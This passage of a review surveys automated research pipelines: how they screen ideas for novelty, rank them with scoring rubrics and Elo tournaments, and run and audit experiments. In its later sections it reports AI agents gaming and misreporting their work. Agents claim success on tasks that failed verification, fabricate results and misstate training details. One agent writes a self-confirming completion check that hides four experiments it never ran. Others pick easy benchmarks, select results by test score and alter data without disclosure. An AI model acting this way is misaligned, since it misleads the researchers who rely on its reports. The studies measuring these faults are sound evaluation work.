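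These rates allow a rough estimate of how much evidence a novelty check provides. If 31% to 49% of copied ideas pass and, say, 90% of new ideas do, then passing multiplies the odds that an idea is new by between 1.8 and 2.9. The effect may be much smaller in practice. The check in Si and colleagues' generator removed only about 1% of proposals, so if a quarter of the proposals were copied, it could have caught at most one copy in 25.

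The 24% figure has several limits as a general estimate. Experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and in four cases the supposed source's own authors lowered the score by two points or more. Those authors may also be inclined to see their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. They did not examine human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether machines copy more than people do. The generator also used a model from 2024. The study does show that a proposal can pass both an automatic check and an expert's reading for novelty even when its method has already been published.

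### A pipeline that formulates its own questions

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes an attempt to screen for all three kinds of gap. A person sets the research area in one or two sentences. An agent then writes a list of questions, picks one, runs the study on a laptop and writes the paper. Fujimura reported every evaluation run, not just the best.

The agent begins by writing down the first three questions that come to mind and marking them as obvious. It then lists at least six technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later, looks for fields outside computer science where each would remove an obstacle, and writes at least twelve more questions. Each question goes through six checks:

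1. Could the study be done without the new technology, which would make the technology mere decoration?
2. Has anyone already applied this technology, or an existing method, to the same problem?
3. Does the main result follow from definitions or from the way the data were produced?
4. Can the AI's judgments be checked against public data?
5. Is the technology, or its published output, available to the agent?
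6. Which decision would each possible answer change, and in what direction?

The second check looks for a published combination, the third for a question that already has an answer, and the sixth for a question that doesn't matter. The agent must revise or drop a question that fails any of the first four checks, and must drop one that fails either of the last two. But the agent judges the results itself, and nothing enforces the checks. In one run, it kept a question about weather forecasts even though it had written in its notes that the mathematical part could have been studied before 2024.

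**How the instructions affected the questions.** Fujimura developed the system over 13 runs, changing the instructions each time. The first run had no set research area, and the agent chose a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes. The next nine runs were set in computer science, and most of the studies the agent chose were about computer systems or AI. In the last of those nine, seven of the 15 questions were about topics like storage and caching, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own storage and computing time.

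Fujimura then added a sentence to the instructions inviting research on societal problems using open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 questions concerned societal problems, compared with none in the two previous runs of the same model. The topic of the chosen study changed from caching to chemical pollution in drinking water. Other instructions changed at the same time, and the restriction to computer science was removed, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. A reader of the finished paper could easily credit the agent with a subject that the instructions had suggested.

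**What the agent chose.** Fujimura then fixed the instructions and reported five runs. The agent wrote 77 questions in nine fields, from health to cultural heritage, and took 33 to 72 minutes per run to choose one. The runs had no access to one another but converged on the same few sources. All five considered AlphaEarth, a dataset that summarizes a year of satellite images of each place as a list of numbers, and four of the five chosen studies used it. Two of the five also used the same inventory of US wetlands. The procedure explains part of this, because few recent technologies have both public output and public data to check it against. Gupta and Pruthi similarly found that another system's proposal titles were more alike than the titles of human papers on the same topics.

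In each run, a different language model acted as a critic and reviewed the agent's top five questions without seeing their scores. It made 119 points over the five runs, and the agent adopted 89 of them at least in part. The critic improved how the agent studied its chosen question. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, it led the agent to replace a map made by a classification program with farmers' own declarations. But it never changed which question the agent chose, partly because the rules barred the agent from using the critic's rankings or suggested topics as grounds for accepting or rejecting a question.

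**How the papers scored.** Two other language models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. Their average scores, out of 5, were:

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model also judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, which is the problem the third check was meant to catch. Fujimura concludes that the system is still weakest at choosing a question whose answer matters and isn't fixed by the design.

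That conclusion fits the scores, but the evidence for it is limited. The study has one author, five reported runs and one research model, and no run left out the checks or the critic to test their effect. Nobody has calibrated the two reviewing models against human judgments of these papers, so where they gave 2.2 for novelty, an expert might give a different score. Fujimura also decided to count the first run, originally a pilot, after seeing the results of three later ones, and reports this as a departure from the plan. The differences between the scores are more informative than their absolute values, since both models rated correctness well above novelty and generality. The agent had chosen each question by adding up its own scores on five criteria, including novelty and generality.

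## Ranking research questions

A search for gaps can leave a pipeline with hundreds of possible questions, and each study takes time and money. Pipelines therefore rank the questions before running any studies, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing them in pairs. A language model usually judges them from descriptions alone, so the value of the ranking depends on how well the model's preferences predict the quality of the finished studies.

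### Scores on several axes

In the simpler method, a model rates each question on a set of axes, such as novelty, feasibility and significance, and software adds up the ratings. Fujimura's agent chose its questions this way. The method is cheap, since a hundred questions need only a hundred ratings, and anyone can see why one question beat another. But the order depends on which axes the designer picked and how much each one counts. Suppose a model rates two questions about Raynaud's syndrome out of 10:

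| Question | Novelty | Feasibility | Significance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do abstracts about Raynaud's contain more commas than abstracts about migraine? | 9 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Does fish oil help people with Raynaud's? | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |

The comma question ranks first because it is easy to answer and nobody has asked it. If significance counted double, the fish oil question would rank first, with 27 points to the comma question's 21.

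Language models also tend to give every idea nearly the same score. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared three model judges with scientists who had rated the same ideas. The models' scores clustered a little above the middle of the scale, even when the models were encouraged to use the extremes. When software used the scores to pick the more novel of two ideas, it agreed with the scientist only 30% to 43% of the time. This is worse than chance, probably because near-identical scores often gave no winner. Agreement rose to between 53% and 61% when the researchers asked the same models to compare the two ideas directly, but rewording the question without altering its meaning could change the answers.

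### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Many pipelines therefore use tournaments, in which a model compares two ideas at a time and picks a winner. Comparing every pair is expensive, as 40 ideas need 780 matches (40 × 39 ÷ 2). A Swiss tournament needs far fewer because it pairs ideas that have similar records so far. Another solution is the Elo system, originally from chess, which gives each competitor a rating and updates it after every match. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing language models on scientific questions, sets out the formulas. The expected score of idea A against idea B is:

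expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

If A has a rating of 1600 and B has 1500, the exponent is −0.25 and A's expected score is 0.64. Ignoring ties, this means that A should win 64% of the time. After the match, the rating changes by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a constant K:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

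A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. With K = 32, if B wins in an upset, A loses about 20 points (32 × 0.64) and B gains the same number. If A wins as expected, A gains only about 12 points and B loses the same number. Surprising results therefore change the ratings most. The order of the matches also matters somewhat, because each update starts from the current ratings.

Gottweis and colleagues describe a tournament of this kind in Google's AI co-scientist. One agent first reviews each hypothesis and discards those that are flawed or already known. A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1200. A ranking agent arranges the matches, tends to pair similar hypotheses, and gives priority to those that are newly added or near the top. For top-ranked hypotheses, the model writes a debate of several turns about novelty, correctness and testability before it picks a winner. Lower-ranked ones get a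 single, shorter comparison.

The results also shape what the system proposes next. One agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the top-ranked ones, and these compete against the originals. Another agent summarizes the patterns in the reviews and debates, and the system adds that summary to the instructions of all the agents.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses generated later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones. Gottweis and colleagues interpret the rise as an improvement in quality, but acknowledge that the ratings are not based on an independent ground truth. The system writes the hypotheses, judges the matches between them and learns from the results, so the ratings could also rise because its hypotheses get better at winning its own debates.

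Two outside checks give limited support. In a blinded test, experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 goals the experts had set. They preferred the co-scientist's output on average, but its mean rank was 2.36, and a random order would give 2.5. Experts also chose five of the 30 top-ranked drugs for a form of leukemia, and three inhibited leukemia cells in the laboratory. In a further test, they chose three drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease, and one worked. These results are promising for the hypotheses, but they don't test the ranking, because nobody tried the low-ranked drugs for comparison.

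### More matches, same judge

A single match is noisy, since a model may choose differently if asked again. Repeating matches averages out this noise but can't remove a consistent bias. Suppose two ideas are equally good, but the judge picks the more ambitiously worded one 60% of the time. That idea has a 60% chance of leading after one match, 75% after 11 matches and 98% after 101, and its rating ends up around 70 points above the other's. The results would be the same if the judge picked it 60% of the time because it was better, so the tournament alone can't show whether the idea ranked higher because of its quality or its wording.

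*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It tested a panel of automated novelty judges on 98 proposals that experts had also rated, and the panel's scores had a correlation of about 0.39 with the experts' ratings. Averaging the scores from three runs of the whole procedure raised the correlation only to 0.41, which suggests that random variation between runs was not the main problem.

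Designers can correct a bias that they know about. Models often favor whichever idea comes first, for instance, so some researchers present each pair in both orders and count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right idea both times. Under that rule, guessing gives 25% rather than 50%. A preference for ambitious wording is harder to remove, because an ambitious idea may really be better. Finding out requires evidence from outside the tournament, and the right evidence depends on what the ranking is supposed to predict:

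- **Approval:** experts who read the idea will like it.
- **Success:** the idea will work when someone tries it.
- **Importance:** the result will matter to the field.

An idea can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, a small change to a training program may work exactly as predicted but not matter to anyone.

### Predicting approval

Bao and colleagues ran the largest study of what scientists think of AI-generated ideas. They collected 121,640 recent preprints from the social sciences, chemistry, medicine and biology, and asked their authors to judge ideas based on their own work. A language model first extracted each paper's scientific puzzle and background, and the researchers discarded material that revealed the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses from what remained. Each author received five hypotheses and rated them on novelty, feasibility,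 probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea. The study received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

The 19 models that answer without a separate reasoning phase tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Models that reason before answering covered a wider range, though Bao and colleagues could not establish whether it was wider or narrower than the human range. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, the claim that an effect or relationship does not exist. In their abstract, Bao and colleagues make the stronger claim that no model does so spontaneously. Two agents that could search the web rarely proposed null hypotheses either. The researchers suggest that this is because models learn from a literature in which negative results seldom appear. This limits any ranking, which can only choose among the questions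 proposed.

Scientists were most willing to adopt ideas that they thought were probably true. Each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists rated ideas that resembled their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them even after the analysis accounted for those ratings. Highly cited scientists rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did but were less willing to adopt them. Ideas in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

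None of the three language-model judges had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any axis. The best was a research agent that searched the literature. Simpler measures of novelty, such as how far an idea's wording differed from the background text, also did little better than chance. Part of the disagreement may come from the scientists' individual tastes, which no judge could fully predict. For comparison, the researchers found that across 26,731 conference submissions, two referees agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

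Bao and colleagues then trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on the scientists' ratings. On new pairs of biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. The best of three general models trained on human preferences scored between 51% and 55%, depending on the axis. The literature-searching agent scored about 60% when it compared ideas directly, so the trained model's gain over it was smaller in that setup.

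The models that wrote and judged the ideas were mostly from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek R1. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The narrow range and lack of null hypotheses may therefore not apply to current systems. The findings about the scientists should hold for longer. Because scientists favor familiar and probable ideas, a ranker that learns to predict their approval perfectly will favor those ideas too.

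### Predicting success

The best-known evidence that approval and success can differ comes from two studies by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang at Stanford University. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they compared ideas from experts in language processing with ideas from an AI agent. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament. Other experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, gave the agent's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

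In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher received one idea at random within a preferred topic. Of the 43 ideas, 24 came from the agent and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average scores out of 10 before and after the researchers carried out the ideas.

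| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, the human ideas had higher averages, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally in both groups, so careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the drop. The agent's tournament may have contributed, because it selected ideas that looked good in writing.

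An idea's score before execution was usually only weakly related to its score afterwards, which is the study's most relevant result for ranking. Among the AI ideas, the ones that seemed more exciting as proposals tended to become less exciting papers. These AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the gap doesn't describe current systems. But the study showed that experts reading a proposal can be poor judges of whether it will work.

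Since then, models have become much better at predicting results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models such as o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two machine-learning ideas would score higher on benchmarks, even with a tool for finding papers. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past comparisons did better, reaching 63.6% accuracy in a test of generalization.

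Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got stronger results from a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards in language processing and removed the results from the descriptions. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the better method in 77.1% of new pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A model had to pick the better method whichever of the two was listed first, so guessing would have scored 25%. On a test set built by other researchers, the best trained version scored 67.5%.

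Outside language processing, the trained models scored 41% to 49%, about the same as GPT-5, so much of their advantage was specific to the field. The leaderboards contain only methods that someone thought worth reporting. A pipeline has to sort through untried ideas, many of them bad, and Mule and colleagues did not test the model in that setting.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, came closer to that setting and used more recent models without special training. Three models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, and the researchers tested them all. Five models then predicted each new score from the description and the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half of the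 variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under simple statistical assumptions, the improvement over an average idea from picking its top-ranked idea would be √0.49, or 70%, of the improvement from picking the best idea.

The five models all underestimated large effects, which matters if a pipeline is meant to find breakthroughs. They did not tend to overrate their own ideas, a common worry when a pipeline judges its own proposals. The 82% may overstate how well the models would do in practice. The researchers had asked for half of the changes to lower the score, and a model could do well partly by recognizing those, whereas in a real pipeline every proposal is meant to help.

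Choosing a good experiment also involves learning from the previous one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems typical of AI research and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. A model that matches the best expert with half the experimental computing has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The recent rate is uncertain because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval: 1.7 to 5 months), but the result is still strong evidence that models are quickly getting better at designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the test does not measure how well models choose what to study.

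### Predicting later papers and citations

Some researchers judge ideas by comparing them with later papers. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had the language model Llama 3.3 propose 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them with the help of a search limited to papers from before June 2023. Software then compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea with no close match scored zero. Any other idea received the score of its most successful match, with citations counting for 60% and publication at a leading conference for 40%. For example, one idea about controlling image generators received the score of a paper with 1,397 citations.

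A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas for novelty. Among the 100 ideas produced with the literature search, those rated more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel but never lead to real research. Among the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which was not statistically significant.

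The design weakens that conclusion. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the "impact" is that of other people's papers with similar wording. An idea that is unlike other work also scores lower almost by definition. Jiang acknowledges this bias toward conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real trends.

The dates are also a problem, because a test of prediction needs a model whose training data ends before the test period begins. Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months into the period, so it may include some of the papers Llama was meant to predict. Jiang treats these six months as a safety margin, but they create this risk. The judge was released in 2025, and its training data may include many of the later papers as well. If so, it could have rated an idea low on novelty because the published version was in that data, which would produce a negative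 correlation even if the judge were working well.

HindSight better supports the more modest claim that the judge's scores did not reflect a large difference in how closely the ideas resembled later research. The judge gave nearly the same overall score to ideas produced with the literature search and ideas produced without it, although 81% of the former matched a later paper and only 42% of the latter did.

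In the newer *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas and compared them with what people published in 2026. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as the human papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approach. In blinded reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that such ideas are weaker rather than overlooked. That is probably true of most of them. But the reviewers were judging ideas that nobody had tried, and the ratings collected by Bao and colleagues suggest that experts favor familiar ideas, so they may have rated a few good ones too low.

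Models trained directly on citation data can predict well which of two papers will be cited more. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. On papers from 2025, after the training period, the best model chose correctly whichever paper was shown first for 83.1% of pairs, compared with 71.7% before training. It also predicted which of two conference submissions had higher review scores (88.5%) and which of two papers drew more attention online (86.3%). Training also improved accuracy when both papers involved the same faculty member or covered similar topics, so the model wasn't relying only on famous names or popular subjects.

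This is strong evidence that a model can learn what a research community will notice. The training gives only a small advantage over the best general models, since GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without it and the trained model scored 82.7%. The larger limitation for a pipeline is that a finished paper's abstract usually reveals the result, which may account for much of the paper's appeal. A pipeline has to rank research questions before anyone knows the answers. Tong and colleagues also used a version of their judge to train a model to propose ideas. Other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time, but nobody has carried them out.

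### Recognizing importance

Citations are the most common stand-in for importance, but they also depend on how many people work on a topic and how quickly they notice a paper. Few researchers followed up on Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, even after a trial supported it, so a ranker trained to predict citations might have placed it low. Tong and colleagues make a related point about papers that are rarely cited at first but become influential later.

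Predicted success can also conflict with importance. If a field already considers a hypothesis 95% likely, confirming it changes little. Information theory puts a number on this. The expected information from a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a yes. The result is 1 bit when p is 50% but about 0.29 bits when p is 95%. A ranker that always picks the idea most likely to work will therefore tend to choose experiments that teach less. It would also pass over a study that is valuable because it shows that a popular method fails. Uncertainty alone is not enough to rank questions, since the comma question might be worth a full bit.

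The formula leaves out how much anyone should care about the answer, which no dataset records directly. Ratings and citations record what people cared about in the past. Bao and colleagues argue that a model can learn a field's current taste from such records, but that it is harder to learn how experts keep revising what counts as a good idea. Even a perfect forecast of a study's impact doesn't determine what to do next. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes forecasting impact from choosing the next step in a particular project, where the right choice depends on the project's situation.

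The studies of rankers don't measure whether a language model can recognize an important question, so they don't show that it can't. Their results are most useful where someone has already established that a problem matters. For example, a pipeline for improving a drug or a widely used algorithm can rank its ideas by predicted success with little loss. When a pipeline chooses its own problems, there must also be a separate reason to think the answers are worth having.

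## Running the study: consistent method and valid design

Once a pipeline has chosen a question, an agent has to turn it into an experiment. In machine learning, this usually means writing a program that trains a network and measures its performance. The first version often crashes, and a version that runs may still measure the wrong thing. Much of the agent's work is therefore trying many versions and deciding which to keep.

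### Searching a tree of experiments

The first version of The AI Scientist followed a fixed plan. According to Lu and colleagues, it ran up to five experiments in order, tried up to four times to repair any that crashed, and kept notes on the results in a journal.

The second version builds a tree of experiments. Each node is one attempt at the experiment, with its plan, code, results, plots and any error messages. The system picks several nodes at a time, and a language model writes a new attempt based on each, either to fix an error or to improve on an attempt that worked. A model that can read images also inspects the plots, and the system treats a node with a misleading or unlabeled plot as faulty, like one that crashed.

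The search has four stages:

1. **Preliminary investigation.** The system looks for a basic version that runs.
2. **Tuning.** It adjusts hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each training step that the network doesn't learn for itself. This stage ends when training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets.
3. **Main experiments.** It carries out the research plan until the computing budget for the stage runs out.
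4. **Ablations.** It removes or changes one part of the method at a time to see how much that part matters.

After each stage, a language model picks the most promising node as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats experiments with different random seeds, which determine chance elements such as a network's initial state, and reports the average and spread of the results.

In one run, the system studied networks that rely on shortcuts, such as recognizing a handwritten digit by its color because each digit usually had the same color in training. It built a dataset of colored digits and tested whether slowing down part of the learning would help. In later nodes, it fixed a crash, tuned the strength of the effect and added two more image datasets. The ablations tested details such as the length of the warm-up period.

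Papers from larger searches received higher scores from the system's own AI reviewer. A larger search gives the system more chances to fix mistakes, but also more chances to get a lucky result, and the model that chooses between nodes has access to each node's performance. It's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each effect contributed.

### From 11,083 papers to a physics manuscript

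A physics calculation can run without errors and still give a plausible but wrong number. *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026) describes a pipeline that tries to prevent this by reproducing published results before attempting anything new. The pipeline started from 11,083 recent papers in condensed-matter physics and produced a manuscript in about six days. It ran in 47 sessions, and each session began with no memory of the others and could use only the files they had left.

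The agent proposed five research directions and chose one about altermagnets, magnetic materials whose atomic moments cancel out overall. Straining such a material can give it a net magnetization. The manuscript's three findings all come from calculations. They describe how a sideways current in manganese telluride depends on the direction of its magnetic order, how strain changes part of that material's magnetization, and how a material with a different symmetry responds to shear.

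Huang counted nine messages that people typed during the run, excluding the standard instructions for each stage. Four supplied paywalled papers, four restarted work after crashes or similar interruptions, and one concerned the state of a computing job. Huang also added three general rules to the agent's reference files after the agent failed to reproduce published results. By this count, people made no decisions about scientific direction, parameters or interpretation.

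The count has two weaknesses. It excludes the three sessions that surveyed the literature, because no transcripts exist. The three added rules are also closer to science than the label "operational" suggests. One requires the agent to recalculate a physical parameter whenever it changes software, which is the kind of advice a supervisor gives a student. Still, the agent chose its own topic from the literature, and Huang's record of the help it received is unusually detailed.

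The reproductions caught a serious error. The agent's first value for one component of the magnetization of manganese telluride was 2.44 times the published value and had the opposite sign. The agent had rated its confidence as high because the result had the right symmetry. In a later session, the agent was told to look for problems, found the published value, and withdrew that rating. After more work it came within 10% of the published value, but with a finer calculation grid its value was 70% off. It therefore refused to certify the result as converged, meaning that finer calculations would not change it much, and the manuscript reports the uncertainty.

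Huang ran the pipeline again without the reproductions to test whether they mattered. The agent had the same reference files and had written the published value, 0.176, in its notes. It calculated 0.066 and did not compare the two numbers in any of the four rounds of review. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from 2026, describes a similar case in which an agent claimed success on all eight tasks although none passed verification. The problem stopped only when the system was designed to require verification.

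After the run, Huang found that the published value of 0.176 had not converged either, so the pipeline had spent days trying to match an unreliable number. Huang concludes that this kind of calibration provides "consistency with published literature, not truth".

### Three checks of consistency

Methodological consistency is agreement among a paper's plan, code, reported numbers and stated method. Anyone with the files can check it:

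- **The numbers regenerate.** Running the code again gives the reported values, for the experiments that the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a system that reruns experiments from agent-written papers for this purpose.
- **The code matches the text.** *SciCoQA* (2026) distinguishes code that does something the paper doesn't mention, code that leaves out something the paper describes, and code that does it differently.
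- **The plan came before the results.** A dated plan lets a reader see what changed after the data came in. *Beyond Execution* (2026) uses the term "methodological hallucinations" for runs that silently break the planned conditions while the code appears to work.

Early pipelines often failed such checks. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation that found invented numbers in The AI Scientist's papers, and a 2025 benchmark in which about 80% of the cases examined had fabricated or invalid results. The best current agents are much more consistent, so these findings are now mainly of historical interest.

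In the most recent study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and an AI judge compared the resulting 135 papers with their code and logs. Only 21 passed every integrity check, but GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of them in its 15 attempts, while six agents had none.

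Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalyzed the judge's verdicts and found few signs of deliberate cheating, such as typing in a result by hand. The usual problem was that the paper described the agent's work slightly inaccurately, for example by reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. The code and the paper disagreed in 52% of the relevant checks across all nine agents, but in none of the relevant checks for GPT-6 Astra.

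They also traced individual numbers to the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. One paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many quantum operations, but the 1.57 in the agent's files was a time in seconds. A program that only searched the files for each number would miss most of these errors.

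The exact pass rates depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, while the original judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed six. GPT-6 Astra may have favored its own work, but Claude Opus 5.5 also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the most consistent by a wide margin, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the result.

### When every number reproduces and the answer is still wrong

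Validity is the ability of a study's design to answer the question it asks. A study can pass all three consistency checks without it.

Suppose a pipeline tests whether the wording of a paper's abstract predicts if other teams will be able to replicate the study. It has 40 papers, each labeled as replicated or not. The pipeline writes 1,000 scoring rules based on different words, keeps the one that matches the most labels, and reports that it is right for 30 of the 40, or 75%. The plan set out this procedure in advance, the code follows it, and anyone who runs the code gets the same result.

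Now suppose that wording has nothing to do with replication, so that each rule is no better than flipping a coin for each paper. A single rule has only about a 0.11% chance of being right 30 times or more. If the rules are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so well is:

1 − (1 − 0.0011)^1000 ≈ 0.67

The pipeline would therefore report 75% or better about two-thirds of the time, even if there were nothing to discover. Its mistake was to choose the rule and test it with the same labels. The rule would be right about half the time on 40 new papers. The consistency checks can't catch the mistake because the paper describes exactly what the pipeline did.

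Lee and colleagues found a similar circularity in one agent's quality control. Claude Fable 5 had planned a set of experiments, but its program for launching them left out four. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but took the list of experiments from the launch program instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 complete. The agent relied on that result in later reviews and never ran the four missing experiments.

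A design can also be too weak to answer its question. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers and compared each paper with the files behind it. The reported results conflicted with the files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 5% of Codex's. But many of Codex's papers rested on experiments too small to support a general conclusion, such as a test of one model on one small dataset.

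Consistency was not enough in Lee's study either. None of the 135 papers, including GPT-6 Astra's 11 consistent ones, met every condition the scientists had set in advance for a successful follow-up. This is a strict standard, and when the researchers required only 90% of the conditions, four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed. Some conditions were scientific targets, so a paper could fail because its idea didn't work, even if its design was valid.

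Formal mathematics is an exception because a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that one verified several of their agents' results. A proof that passes is valid, so a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For experiments, no program can verify in general that a dataset or measurement suits the question.

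### Faults hidden from the reader

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four faults that can invalidate a study: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only favorable results. Both systems worked on an invented task, so the language models could not have memorized the answers. In this task, a network had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes.

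**Benchmarks.** Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list 82% of the time, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly across difficulty levels until it could see the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest group then rose from 18% to 47%.

To check for leaked data, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that did not use the test labels in training should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used those labels in training. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and four of those runs had reported scores of 97% or more. It did not always disclose the change in the finished papers.

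The systems could report either or both of two equally reasonable performance measures. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems chose the measure that made their results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions mentioned first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with a measure of its own.

**Selective reporting.** Machine-learning researchers normally use one part of the data to train a network, a second to choose between versions, and a third, the test set, for a single final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked it to pick the best. They swapped the test scores so the experiment with the worst results on the first two parts had the best test score. The AI Scientist never picked that experiment before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure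 rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were choosing partly by test score, which is the same mistake as using the same 40 labels to choose a rule and to test it.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could detect the four faults. For each fault, the model examined 200 projects, half of which had that fault.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
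| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Its warnings multiplied the odds of a fault by 47.0/44.3, or less than 1.1. With the logs and code, they multiplied the odds by 78.3/30.0, or about 2.6. This is useful but far from conclusive, since the model still missed about a fifth of the faulty projects.

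The gain from logs may be smaller in practice. Some faults were too rare to study, so the researchers inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. The inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also old, and a current model might find more faults with or without logs. But even a current model could not recover information that a paper leaves out, such as the number of failed experiments before the one it reports.

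The two pipelines ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current systems. But selective reporting still occurs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2026 case study in which agents trained many nearly identical networks, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher corrected for that selection.

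### Do agents change their minds?

A valid design is little use if the agent ignores the results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown metal ions by adding chemicals to a solution. The agents did well on many of the procedural tasks, but even the best scored below 60% on the hardest versions of two chemical identification tasks.

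The researchers then examined a sample of the agents' written reasoning, step by step:

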